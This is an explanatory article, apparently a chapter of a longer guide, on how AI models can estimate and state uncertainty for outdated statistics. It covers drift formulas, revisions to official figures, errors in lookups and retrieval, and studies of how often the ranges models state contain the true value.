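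Alam and colleagues also ran a test that earlier researchers had used, in which a prompt tells the model to forecast as if from an earlier date. On this test, ChatGPT did about as well as established forecasting methods. The difference is probably because the model's training data already included what happened next, a problem that the Federal Reserve Board's study of recall also raised. A developer who tests an assistant only on dates before its cutoff may therefore conclude that it handles current numbers well, and find out only from users that it doesn't.

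## Calculating how far a number may have moved

An assistant that knows its figure is two years old still has to estimate how wrong it may be now. It can use a model of drift, which is a formula for how far a number of that kind tends to move over time. Three models cover most of the numbers people ask about: one for quantities that grow steadily, such as populations, one for prices, and one for rates that tend to return to a usual level, such as unemployment. Each takes the old value, its age and a few inputs from past data, and gives a central estimate of the current value and a spread around it. The three examples use illustrative inputs that do not describe any real city, share or country. They also assume that errors follow a bell curve, so a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the central estimate.

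### Steady growth at an uncertain rate

A city's population usually grows at a similar rate from year to year, but nobody knows the exact rate since the last estimate. Let *P* be the old figure, *t* its age in years and *g* the expected yearly growth. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the growth rate, and *b* the standard deviation of the error in the old figure. Then

centre = *P* × (1 + *g*)^*t*

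spread = √(*b*² + (*s* × *t*)²)

90% range = centre × (1 ± 1.645 × spread)

Suppose a city had 1,000,000 residents 2.5 years ago. It grows by 1% a year with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the old figure has an error of 1%.

- The centre is 1,000,000 × 1.01^2.5, or about 1,025,000.
- Uncertain growth contributes 0.5% × 2.5 = 1.25%.
- The spread is √(1.00² + 1.25²) = 1.60%.
- The range is the centre plus or minus 2.63%, or about 0.998 to 1.052 million.

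The starting figure could realistically be off by 1%. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) notes that the UN's and the US Census Bureau's figures for world population in 2023 differed by 0.8%, or 66 million people.

The growth term is proportional to age because the model uses a single unknown growth rate for the whole period. If the true rate was half a percentage point higher than expected, the figure falls another half a per cent behind every year. If the deviations were independent from year to year, they would partly cancel out, and the term would be only 0.5% × √2.5 = 0.8%.

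### Prices that follow a random walk

Share prices behave more like the second case. In a *random walk*, each change is independent of the changes before it. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, then grows in proportion to time, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time.

The model applies this to the logarithm of the price, because prices change by multiplication. On a logarithmic scale, doubling and halving are steps of equal size, and the price can never fall below zero. If *σ* is the *volatility*, the standard deviation of the change in the logarithm over one year, then

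90% range = *P* × e^(±1.645 × *σ* × √*t*)

If a price of 100 is 18 months old and has an annual volatility of 50%, the spread is 0.5 × √1.5 = 0.612, and e^(1.645 × 0.612) is 2.74. The range therefore runs from 100 / 2.74 to 100 × 2.74, or about 37 to 274. It extends much further above 100 than below it, although under the model, a price above 274 is exactly as likely as one below 37.

Even after one month, the range would be 79 to 127. With a volatility of 15%, which is closer to that of a broad share index, the range after 18 months would be 74 to 135.

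### Rates that return to a long-run mean

Unemployment can't wander off without limit as a share price can. It rises in recessions and falls again afterwards, so a very old figure says little about today's rate, but the long-run average still does. Let *x* be the old value, *m* the long-run mean, *σ* the long-run standard deviation and *k* the speed of reversion. Then

centre = *m* + (*x* − *m*) × e^(−*k* × *t*)

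spread = *σ* × √(1 − e^(−2 × *k* × *t*))

90% range = centre ± 1.645 × spread

Suppose unemployment was 4.2% two years ago, with a long-run mean of 5%, a long-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and a reversion rate of 0.3 a year. After two years, e^(−0.6) = 55% of the original 0.8-point gap remains, so the centre is 4.56%. The spread is 1.5 × √(1 − e^(−1.2)) = 1.25 points. The range is 4.56 ± 2.06, or about 2.5% to 6.6%. After ten years it would be only a little wider, from 2.5% to 7.4%. Unemployment tends to jump in a recession and come down slowly, so the bell curve is a rough fit and the upper bound is probably too low.

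The United Nations uses a model of this kind for birth rates. For countries that have completed the fall from large to small families, it moves forecast fertility towards a long-term level for each country, as *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) explains. That level is the model's weak point. By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman in 55 countries and territories. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped below 1.5 again. If the assumed level is wrong, the central estimate moves towards the wrong value as the figure ages, and the range stops widening, so it can't make up for the error. But the error takes time to appear. Over 15 years, the paper's neural network, trained without any assumed recovery, was only as accurate as the UN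 model.

The three models differ most in how fast the spread due to drift grows. The table gives this spread as a multiple of its size after one year, using the inputs above.

| Age | Steady growth | Random walk | Return to a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 years | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 16 years | 16 | 4 | 1.5 |

A developer can therefore choose a model by measuring how much a statistic has typically changed over one year and over four years. The wrong choice makes little difference when a value is one year old, but a large difference when it is ten years old.

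### Combining several errors

The city example combined two errors by adding their variances and taking the square root. This is correct when the errors are independent, because they often point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The error in the starting figure alone would give a margin of ±1.6%, and uncertain growth alone would give ±2.1%. Combining them this way gives ±2.6%, whereas adding the two margins would give ±3.7%, which is too wide.

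If the errors are related, the formula needs another term:

total variance = *a*² + *c*² + 2 × *r* × *a* × *c*

Here *a* and *c* are the two standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. Errors in a city's estimated population and growth rate can easily be related. If a statistical office misses some immigrants to the city, both its population estimate and the growth rate it calculates from its estimates will be too low. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin in the example rises from ±2.6% to ±3.2%.

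### Projecting the trend before widening the range

The range should be centered on the expected current value rather than the old number. In the city example, the expected population is now 1.025 million. A margin of 2.6% around the old figure of 1,000,000 would give a range of 0.974 to 1.026 million, which puts the expected population almost at the upper bound. If the model is right, this "90% range" has only a 53% chance of containing the actual population.

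Widening the range around the old figure can restore the coverage, but the margin would have to grow to ±4.6%, making the range about 70% wider than the one centred on the projected value. The true population would also be above the range in nearly all the remaining misses. Applying the expected growth first removes an error that the assistant could have predicted, without widening the range.

The trend itself can be wrong in the same direction for decades. ONS, the UK's statistics office, compared its population projections since 1971 with later estimates and found that the projections had consistently underestimated net migration. All the projections for mid-2022 were too low. The one from 1983 put the population at 58.6 million, 9 million below the later estimate of 67.6 million. When past errors are mostly in one direction, an assistant should correct the centre of its new range by the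 average past error before calculating a margin.

### How wrong population projections have been

An assistant that updates an old population figure is making a small projection, so the accuracy of past professional projections is a useful check on its inputs. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared UN and World Bank projections for individual countries with later estimates. The table shows the absolute errors, calculated from the study's rates of increase.

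| Years ahead | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 4.5% | 2% |
| 10 | about 7% | 4% |
| 20 | about 12% | 8% |
| 30 | 17% | 12% |

The median error grows in proportion to time, as in the steady-growth model. In a random walk, a median error of 2% at five years would have grown to only about 5% at 30 years.

The illustrative inputs are also reasonable for an ordinary country. They give a margin of ±4.4% at five years, close to the roughly ±4.9% that a median error of 2% implies if errors follow a bell curve. But errors across all countries don't follow one closely. In a bell curve the median error is about 85% of the average error, whereas at five years it was less than half the average because a few countries had very large errors. Errors were largest for small countries. In projections 20 years ahead, they averaged 19% for countries with fewer than a million people and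 4% for those with at least 100 million.

The National Research Council found that estimates of the current population were off by about 3% on average, and that these errors explained at least 60% of the bias in five-year population projections but only about 10% in 30-year ones. The figures an assistant needs to update are usually one to three years old, so their original accuracy may matter more than the growth rate.

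Errors for smaller areas partly cancel in a larger total. According to Bulatao, projections 5 to 15 years ahead had seven or eight times as much error for countries as for the world. The same happens within countries. Data For India's *Population projections and their track record* reports that official projections of India's national population missed the last three census counts by one to two percentage points, but the 2006 projections of the 2011 population were 6.5% too low for the state of Tamil Nadu and 6.1% too low for Bihar. An assistant that used the national record to set its margin for a state would be badly overconfident.

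The UN Population Division now publishes ranges with its projections. Its latest report, *World Population Prospects 2024*, projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, a web page based on the UN data, gives the 95% ranges as 9.42 to 9.90 billion for 2050 and 9.05 to 11.44 billion for 2100. The margin is about 2.5% either way in 2050 and 12% in 2100. It grows at an increasing rate, probably because an error in the number of births today also changes the number of parents later.

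These ranges may be somewhat narrow. Bulatao reports that 11 world forecasts made since 1957 missed the population in 2000 by 2.6% on average, although some were made only a few years ahead. *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia* (Swanson, 2025) applies a simpler method to the world projections and gets similar results with more uncertainty. The UN has also raised its probability that the population will peak this century from about 30% to 80% over a decade, and cut its figure for 2100 by 6%.

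National projections can move even faster. The projected UK population for mid-2045 rose from 71.0 to 76.1 million between two sets of projections, according to GAD's *2022-based population projections*, a bulletin from the UK government's actuaries. In a newer set, described in Black Country Radio's *New official projections reveal year UK population will hit record 71 million*, the population peaks at 72.5 million in 2054, so the figure for 2045 must have fallen by at least 3.6 million.

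### How much official figures change after publication

Economic growth in a past quarter doesn't drift, but the estimate of it can be revised, so revision is often a larger source of error in economic statistics than any change in the economy since then. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compared the first estimate of US GDP growth in each quarter from 1999 to 2022 with the latest one. The average revision was zero, but the average absolute revision was 1.21 percentage points and the standard deviation was 1.56. These are annualised rates, which show how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. A 90% range is the first estimate plus or minus 2.6 points, so a first estimate of 2.0% gives a range of −0.6% to 4.6% for the latest one.

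Two more estimates follow within two months of the first, but they are hardly any closer to the figure's latest value. The standard deviation of the remaining revision falls only from 1.56 to 1.50 points. Most of the change comes later, when tax records and economic censuses arrive and when statisticians change their definitions.

A developer can easily pick the wrong input for this calculation. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, gives an average revision of 0.52 percentage points for 2000 to 2024, but only between the first and third estimates (BEA 2026). A 90% range based on that number would be ±1.1 points and would contain the latest value only about half the time. BEA also reports that these early revisions have more than halved since 2010–2014, so margins based on the whole period may be too wide for new figures. For individual states' growth, the average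 revision from the first estimate to the annual update was 1.92 points.

An assistant's memory adds its own error. When Federal Reserve Board researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published growth figures of the 2010s, its typical error was 0.55 points. Combining that with the 1.56-point error from revisions gives √(0.55² + 1.56²) = 1.65 points. The margin rises only from ±2.6 to ±2.7 because squaring the errors gives the larger one more weight. Even this small increase may be too much, since models blend the first and revised figures, and a blended answer already contains part of the revision.

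A range must fit the exact quantity in the question, such as the total number of US jobs. Once a year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) replaces its survey-based estimate of that total with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance records. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports that this lowered the figure for March 2025 by 862,000 jobs. That is only 0.5%, so a range for the total can be very narrow.

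Revisions to the monthly change in jobs can be large relative to the change itself, because it is a small difference between two very large numbers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) reports that half of all revisions to the monthly change since 1980, from the first estimate to the most recent, lie between −58,000 and +67,000 jobs. If the revisions follow a bell curve, a 90% range extends about 150,000 jobs on either side of the first estimate. A first estimate of 150,000 new jobs would then be compatible with a true figure between no growth and a gain of 300,000. USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* (2026) reports that the first estimate for June 2025 was a gain of 147,000 jobs, which two revisions turned into a loss of 13,000.

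The length of the record also matters. In the ten years before the revision of 0.5%, no annual revision had exceeded 0.3%, so a developer who relied on those ten years would have set the range too narrow. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland looked at revisions since 1980 and found that most were within ±0.5% and that the 0.5% revision was not an obvious outlier. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the next revision, for March 2026, at only −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%, although the figure for the information industry rose by 3%.

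### Where the formulas break

All three models assume that a number will keep changing roughly as it has in the past. Sometimes that pattern breaks, and the new value is far outside the range past changes would suggest.

**A new census** can change a population estimate even if the population itself hasn't changed. The National Research Council reports that Nigeria's 1991 census led the UN to cut its estimates of the country's population by almost 30%. For the city in the first example, with its spread of 1.6%, a cut of that size would be more than 18 standard deviations. Smaller corrections are routine. ONS found that most of the error in its 2010-based projections came from the starting population, which it had last checked against a census in 2001. An assistant can allow for this by assuming a starting error that grows with the time since the last census.

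**A changed definition** produces a different figure for what looks like the same quantity, as with Jakarta's rise in the UN's ranking of cities. The definition of US GDP changes about every five years. Widening the range is a poor remedy because the old figure may still be correct under the old definition.

**A currency reform** does the same to prices. If a country replaces 1,000 units of its old currency with one unit of a new one, a price of 100 becomes 0.10 overnight, although nothing has become cheaper. For a price with a volatility of 50%, that is a fall of 11 standard deviations over 18 months. No useful range could include it, but an assistant that knows about the reform can divide the old price by 1,000. An assistant that doesn't know can at least state the currency and date of its price.

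**A shock** changes the quantity itself. Ten countries joined the European Union in 2004, and many of their citizens then moved to the UK. The official projections made from 2004 data missed this because, as ONS explains, statisticians can't base an assumption on a new trend until it has appeared in the data for several years. Turning points have also caused large overestimates. *The evolution of population projections since 1955*, from the OBR, the UK's fiscal watchdog, describes how the 1965 projection assumed that the baby boom's high birth rates would continue. That projection overestimated the population 25 years later by 9.5 million.

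A developer can account for the chance of a break. Suppose that 3% of comparable series break each year, and that every break puts the value outside the range. Over 2.5 years, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.97^2.5, or 7.3%. A range with 90% coverage in normal times would then have an overall coverage of 0.927 × 90% = 83%. To get back to 90%, the developer has to calculate the normal range at 97% coverage, which widens the city's range from 0.998–1.052 million to about 0.989–1.061 million.

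The 3% is a guess, and it is hard to improve because breaks are rare in any one series. Corrections that a developer learns from past errors have a similar weakness, because the corrected ranges contain the true value less often as conditions change. After about three and a half years, the chance of a break in this example exceeds 10%, so no range built for normal times can contain the true value 90% of the time. The assistant can then add a condition to the range, such as "about 1.00 to 1.07 million, unless a new census has changed the figures".

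## What stays uncertain after the assistant looks the number up

An assistant that can search may not need to estimate how much an old figure has changed, because it can look for a newer one. But even the newest figure describes a past date, and the lookup can introduce errors. In tests from 2026, models often found the right page and still gave a wrong answer.

### The steps of a lookup

Suppose again that a user asks in early December 2026 how many people live in New York, and this time the assistant searches. It has to take five steps, and each can remove an error or add one.

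| Step | In this example | Error it removes | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the definition | The city, not the metropolitan area | Confusion between the two | The user may have meant the other one |
| Choose the source | The Census Bureau | Copying mistakes on other websites | The source may define the quantity in its own way |
| Find the latest vintage | Vintage 2025, from May 2026 | Revisions up to that vintage | A false trend, if the assistant compares the figure with one from an older vintage |
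| Read the reference date | 1 July 2025 | A wrong date on a correct number | An age that is ten months too low, if the assistant uses the publication date |
| Carry the value forward or report it as dated | Report 8,584,629 as of July 2025 | Predictable drift, if the assistant carries it forward | A wrong growth rate |

Looking the number up gives the assistant a value that is 17 months old instead of 29, and should prevent a memory error. But the number may have changed since July 2025, and the published figure may itself be wrong.

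Whether the assistant should project a published figure forward depends on how much the number has likely changed since then, compared with the other errors in it. At its latest pace, New York would lose about 17,000 people between July 2025 and December 2026, far less than the Bureau's last revision of 119,000, so the assistant can give the published figure with its date. In fast-growing Celina, another 17 months at the latest growth rate would put the population about 37% above the published figure, so someone who wants to know how many people live there now needs the projection.

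Small models can easily get the arithmetic of a projection wrong. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of AI agents for financial questions, tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on calculations with company figures. The model got 29% right and failed on every year-over-year change. It reported a 9.44% fall, from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, as a 6.83% rise. Ministral 3 8B, a newer small model, got 72% right but dropped the minus sign in every change it got wrong. An assistant that can run code should use code for this arithmetic.

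### One request, entered 25 times

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested what happens when a user names the source but leaves the rest of the lookup to ChatGPT. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, asked for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, based on the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same prompt 25 times. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the prompt and gives the results:

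| Set-up | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Same conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

Each full table has 56 growth rates, covering seven countries over eight years. The percentages presumably describe individual rates, because marking five whole tables right or wrong could only give multiples of 20%, not 14%. They don't show how large the errors were. If the correct rate were 1.1%, an answer of 1.2% would matter little to most users, but 3% would be badly misleading.

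The difference between 34% and 17% is weak evidence that long conversations help. Within a conversation, the model can see its earlier tables and may repeat them, so ten such requests are closer to one trial than to ten. The five requests with the report loaded have the same weakness. Still, 14% is a poor result for a model with access to the correct source, and it shows that having the right document doesn't guarantee the right number.

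A vague request makes the lookup harder. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting of statisticians, lists 20 possible sources for "economic growth and inflation indicators" and 11 measures that might fit, including several price indices. Another slide compares an AI tool's debt figure of 117.1 with the official figures of 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, so the answer was wrong under both definitions. A range wide enough to include both official figures would have hidden the user's need to know which kind of debt the number described.

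### Writing a query instead of a number

The IMF's remedy, also called StatGPT, uses the language model only to turn a user's plain-language question into a query for an official database, which returns the published figure. As Tebrake and colleagues emphasise, the model doesn't generate the number, so errors in its recall can't change the figure. For users of ordinary chatbots, they recommend starting with broad prompts, then settling on one dataset, and finally asking for specific values from it.

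A query can still return the wrong series. Data Stewards' *Research radar StatGPT and the fourth wave of open data* warns that if a database describes its contents poorly, a system may match "inflation" with whichever indicator is easiest to find. The user would then get an exact official figure for a quantity they didn't ask about.

The query must also specify the right vintage, meaning the version of the data published at a particular time. cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, a third-party tool that connects assistants to IMF data, keeps old vintages as separate datasets and leaves them out of its list unless the assistant requests them. This default is sensible for users who want the newest figure. But a user who asks what the IMF expected in October 2025 needs that month's vintage, and today's figure for the same year would be wrong.

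An assistant that writes the final reply itself can also change the number after retrieving it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a protocol that compares each number in a reply with the value from the database. In its example, a model gave Philippine GDP growth in 2024 as 5.69%, and the number failed a check for an exact match, probably because the model had rounded it. A developer therefore has to decide how much rounding to allow. The model had also written that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, and checking the number can't show whether "projected" is correct.

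An assistant can query a number only where an official database accepts queries. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* programme is preparing its datasets for use by AI systems, and the IMF wants other agencies to open theirs to structured queries. Many of the African health statistics that models fail to recall are in tables inside PDF reports, so an assistant still has to find and read those reports.

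### Numbers that nobody has published yet

A user who asks for this month's inflation rate wants a number that doesn't exist yet. The assistant can report last month's rate with its date, or estimate this month's from recent news and data, which economists call a *nowcast*.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, tested models on this task with a benchmark called LiveMacroEval. Four models with web search estimated 16 US indicators every hour until the official release, for releases from December 2025 to May 2026. The true values were not public when the models answered, so the models could not have memorised them or found them online.

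The main score compares each model with the consensus of professional economists in a Bloomberg survey. It gives more weight to indicators whose surprises have moved share prices more in the past:

score = (*C* − *M*) / (*C* + *M*)

Here *C* is the squared error in predicting the stock market's reaction from the economists' consensus, and *M* is the same error for the model's estimates. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the economists. GPT-5 scored +0.004, so its error was about 0.8% smaller than theirs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three scored somewhat lower.

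The models and the economists tied overall, but results differed widely between indicators. The models tended to do better than the economists on production and housing, where new data arrive often, and worse on inflation and consumer spending. The inflation result fits what Alam and colleagues found, that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were inaccurate and stale, although a model that can search for recent data has an advantage over one that can't.

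Adding an independent verifier seems to help. In a later test in July and August 2026, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent scored −0.080, while a team that included a verifier scored +0.020. The single agent departed too far from the consensus and got the direction right on only 38% of releases. The team stayed closer and got the direction right 54% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also let GPT-5 continue for five days after three of the releases. Within a day, its answers had moved to the official figure.

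| Figure | GPT-5's estimates before the release | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, March 2026 | About 2.7% in early April, about 3% from 8 April | 3.3% |
| Unemployment rate, March 2026 | 4.40 to 4.45% | 4.3% |
| GDP growth, first quarter of 2026 | 2.1 to 2.3% | 2.0% |

All three official figures were outside the band of earlier estimates. A user who treated the small differences between GPT-5's hourly answers as a measure of its uncertainty would have been far too confident. The models were prompted for a single best estimate of each indicator, so the study can't show whether they would have given better ranges if asked.

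### Why the IMF's test went so much worse

ChatGPT got most growth rates wrong in the IMF's test, while GPT-5 reliably found new official figures in LiveMacroEval. The tasks differed in several ways:

- **How easy the number was to find.** The latest US inflation rate is in every newspaper on the day of its release. Italy's growth in 2019, according to one particular edition of an IMF report, is in far fewer places.
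- **How much the prompt specified.** LiveMacroEval's prompt gave the exact indicator, its unit, the month and the type of change, such as month over month or year over year. It also listed official sources and told the model to use the latest revision. The IMF's prompt said only "economic growth rates" and left the model to work out which edition was the latest.
- **How many numbers one answer needed.** The IMF wanted 56 rates from one report in a single reply. LiveMacroEval asked for fewer than a dozen indicators at a time.
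- **What counted as success.** LiveMacroEval's check after publication covered one model and three prominent figures, and it looked at whether the estimates settled on the official value. The IMF measured how often the answers were correct.

Only a test with the same model and the same figures could show which difference matters most. The prompt is the easiest to change, because an assistant can fill in the missing details itself before it searches. It could rewrite "economic growth in Italy" as "annual change in Italy's real GDP in 2025, in per cent, latest estimate" and tell the user about the change.

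### Outdated pages can replace correct answers

An old page may stay online for years after a new figure replaces its own. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* quotes a description of search rankings as "slightly arbitrary", so the old page may well come first.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how badly such a page can mislead a model. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or online platform rules. They asked a model about each case without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with a document that supported the old answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

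Without being told to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. Telling an assistant to always prefer search results over its memory may therefore make some answers worse.

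Models would avoid this if they noticed that a document was out of date. To test whether they do, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the cases and showed models the same document twice, dating the question once before the guidance changed and once after. Changing the date alone made little difference to the answers. But when the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

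None of the four subject areas covers statistical series, so the rates may differ for populations or prices. The remedy should suit official statistics well, because a new vintage replaces the old one on a known date. A search tool could label the 2024 vintage of New York's population "replaced on 14 May 2026" instead of giving only its publication date. The researchers also tried ranking newer documents higher, which reduced the switches to wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. This worked only when the dates were accurate, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

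### The newest page is not always the right one

A rule to use the newest page would fail even if every date were accurate. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. Search raised the accuracy of the best model, GPT-5.4, from 48.6% to 70.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. Many of the questions came from a deliberately difficult set, so users would probably see fewer errors on ordinary questions.

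To find out where the search went wrong, Hu and colleagues checked whether the model had retrieved the necessary information. They then gave it only the pages with the answer, and later added back the other pages. If it succeeded with only the answer pages but failed with all of them, the extra pages had misled it. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, most failures happened after retrieval, mainly because of conflicting information.

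A further experiment used fixed sets of pages to compare different kinds of misleading material. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

| Pages the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only pages with the answer | 70.8% |
| Those and outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Those and a mix of outdated pages and pages about a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same mix with false or falsely redated pages added | 43.1% |
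| The same pages as in the row above, without their web addresses | 34.0% |

The amount of misleading text was similar in each case, so the kind of page mattered more than the quantity. Outdated pages alone did modest damage, perhaps because the model could choose the newest page. That strategy fails when a newer page covers a slightly different quantity, such as a figure for the United States instead of the world. In the New York example, the model could choose a recent article about the metropolitan area over an older page with the correct figure for the city. An assistant should therefore check what each figure measures before it compares dates.

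Asking the model to judge each page and discard the bad ones raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when some pages were false. It slightly lowered accuracy when no pages were false, and it made another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, much less accurate on the sets with false pages. A weak model can evidently discard the page with the answer.

### When a looked-up number needs no range

A current price from a live feed needs no range. *FinVeriQA* also tested Mistral-7B on the current share prices of ten companies. From memory, the model was off by 210% on average and gave Tesla's price as $1.00 when it was $407.43. With a live quote, it gave all ten prices correctly. The benchmark by Hu and colleagues leaves out such prices because they require a specialised tool instead of a web search.

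An assistant that looks up a share price should still say what time the price is from. If a share has an annual volatility of 50%, the random-walk formula gives a 90% range of about ±5% after one trading day. Yesterday's closing price, though exact for yesterday, is therefore only an estimate of the current price.

An assistant can leave out the range when the source records exactly what the user asked about, the record is final, and the value can't have changed since. Closing prices on past days meet these conditions, as does a central bank's interest rate between decisions. Questions about a publication's contents also qualify, so an assistant can say exactly what growth rate appeared in the first estimate for a recent quarter. If the user asks how fast the economy grew that quarter, the assistant should include the range because the published number is only an estimate.

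For a population, a full range may be more than a casual user needs, but the answer should at least say what could change. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is a poor substitute. The Market Research Society, a British professional body, expects users to ignore such warnings over time, and Tebrake fears the same because the numbers look plausible. A specific note tells the user what to check. For New York in December 2026, the assistant could answer:

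> New York City had about 8.58 million residents on 1 July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's latest estimates, from May 2026. The Bureau will probably revise this figure in its next annual release. Its last two releases each raised the previous year's figure by more than 100,000.

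## How often the ranges models state contain the true value

When an assistant can't look up a number, it can give a range to show how far off its remembered value may be. Models readily state ranges when asked, and researchers have compared thousands of these ranges with known values. In most tests, far fewer ranges contained the true value than the stated confidence level implied.

### A score for width and misses

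Coverage alone favours ranges that are much too wide. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also counts the width. For a range from *l* to *u*, let α be one minus the stated level. Then

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the true value

Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero if the range contains the true value. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance between the range and the true value adds 20 to the score. If the true value is 13, the range 8 to 12 scores 4 + 20 × 1 = 24, while the range 5 to 15 scores 10. If the true value were 11, the narrower range would score better, with 4 against 10.

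The factor 2/α makes honest bounds the best strategy. Let *F*(*l*) be the probability that the true value is below *l*. Raising the lower bound by one small unit makes the range one unit narrower, but it adds 2/α units of penalty whenever the true value is below the bound. The derivative of the expected score is therefore

−1 + (2/α) × *F*(*l*)

The derivative for the lower bound is zero when *F*(*l*), the probability below *l*, equals α/2. If that probability is smaller than α/2, raising the bound improves the expected score, and if it is larger, lowering the bound does. For the upper bound, the derivative is 1 − (2/α) × (1 − *F*(*u*)), which is zero when the probability above *u* is also α/2. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the best range leaves 5% on each side.

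Suppose a model's error for a city's population follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 people. These are the average scores for three ranges around its estimate, each with a stated level of 90%:

| Range | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| ±8,200 | 59% | 63,000 |
| ±16,400 | 90% | 41,000 |
| ±32,900 | 99.9% | 66,000 |

A model scores about as badly when its ranges are half as wide as they should be as when they are twice as wide. The score alone can't show whether the ranges are too narrow or too wide, so a tester should also report coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value.

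The ordinary score also lets large numbers dominate an average. A range of 8 to 12 million scores 24 million if the true value is 13 million, which would outweigh any result for an unemployment rate. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore replaces the bounds and the true value with their logarithms, so that only proportions matter. With natural logarithms, 8 to 12 scores ln(12/8) + 20 × ln(13/12) = 2.0 whether the numbers are written in millions or in full, and 5 to 15 scores ln(15/5) = 1.1. The best bounds stay the same because logarithms preserve the order of numbers. But zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so this version can't score GDP growth or monthly changes in jobs.

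### Statistics about the past

The ranges models stated very rarely contained the true value on questions about population statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life. The questions came in equal parts from a personality survey, a US health survey, international health data, and job and salary data from the website Glassdoor. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data so that models would have to estimate most of them instead of recalling a published figure.

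Models had to give a 95% range with each answer, but only 9 to 44% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some models declined to answer up to a third of the questions, often by asking for clarification, so their results may reflect only the easier questions.

Well-calibrated ranges would have been very wide. Half of Opus's estimates were off by more than about 23%. If its errors followed a bell curve, a range would have to extend 67% to either side of the estimate to contain the true value 95% of the time. Many ranges were also centered on the wrong values. On the health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median of the true values was 40.3%.

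In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) used the same health survey and Glassdoor, along with Pitchbook, a database of company finance. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, to estimate 178 averages, such as the mean weight of adults with diabetes who take medication for depression. The models gave a full probability distribution for each average rather than two bounds.

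These models were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about jobs and salaries. For company finance, even the best models' ranges had to extend three standard deviations to either side of the center to include 80% of the true values. In a bell curve, 1.28 are enough, so the models' distributions were less than half as wide as they should have been.

Models didn't always give better ranges on subjects where their estimates were more accurate. Renda and colleagues compared o4-mini's estimates with the average of five random records from the same data. The model's estimate was closer to the truth on 74% of the health questions but only 37% of the Glassdoor questions. Yet models were overconfident on the health questions and underconfident on the Glassdoor questions.

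The direction of the errors also differed between the two studies. Renda and colleagues found that models tended to estimate too high in all three subjects, while Hobor and colleagues found that estimates were too low on the health survey. Shifting every range up or down by a fixed amount could therefore make some of them worse.

### Numbers that were still to come

Models did better on numbers in the news. Qin and Andriushchenko used articles to generate 1,000 questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested 11 models with earlier knowledge cutoffs. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% range.

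| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

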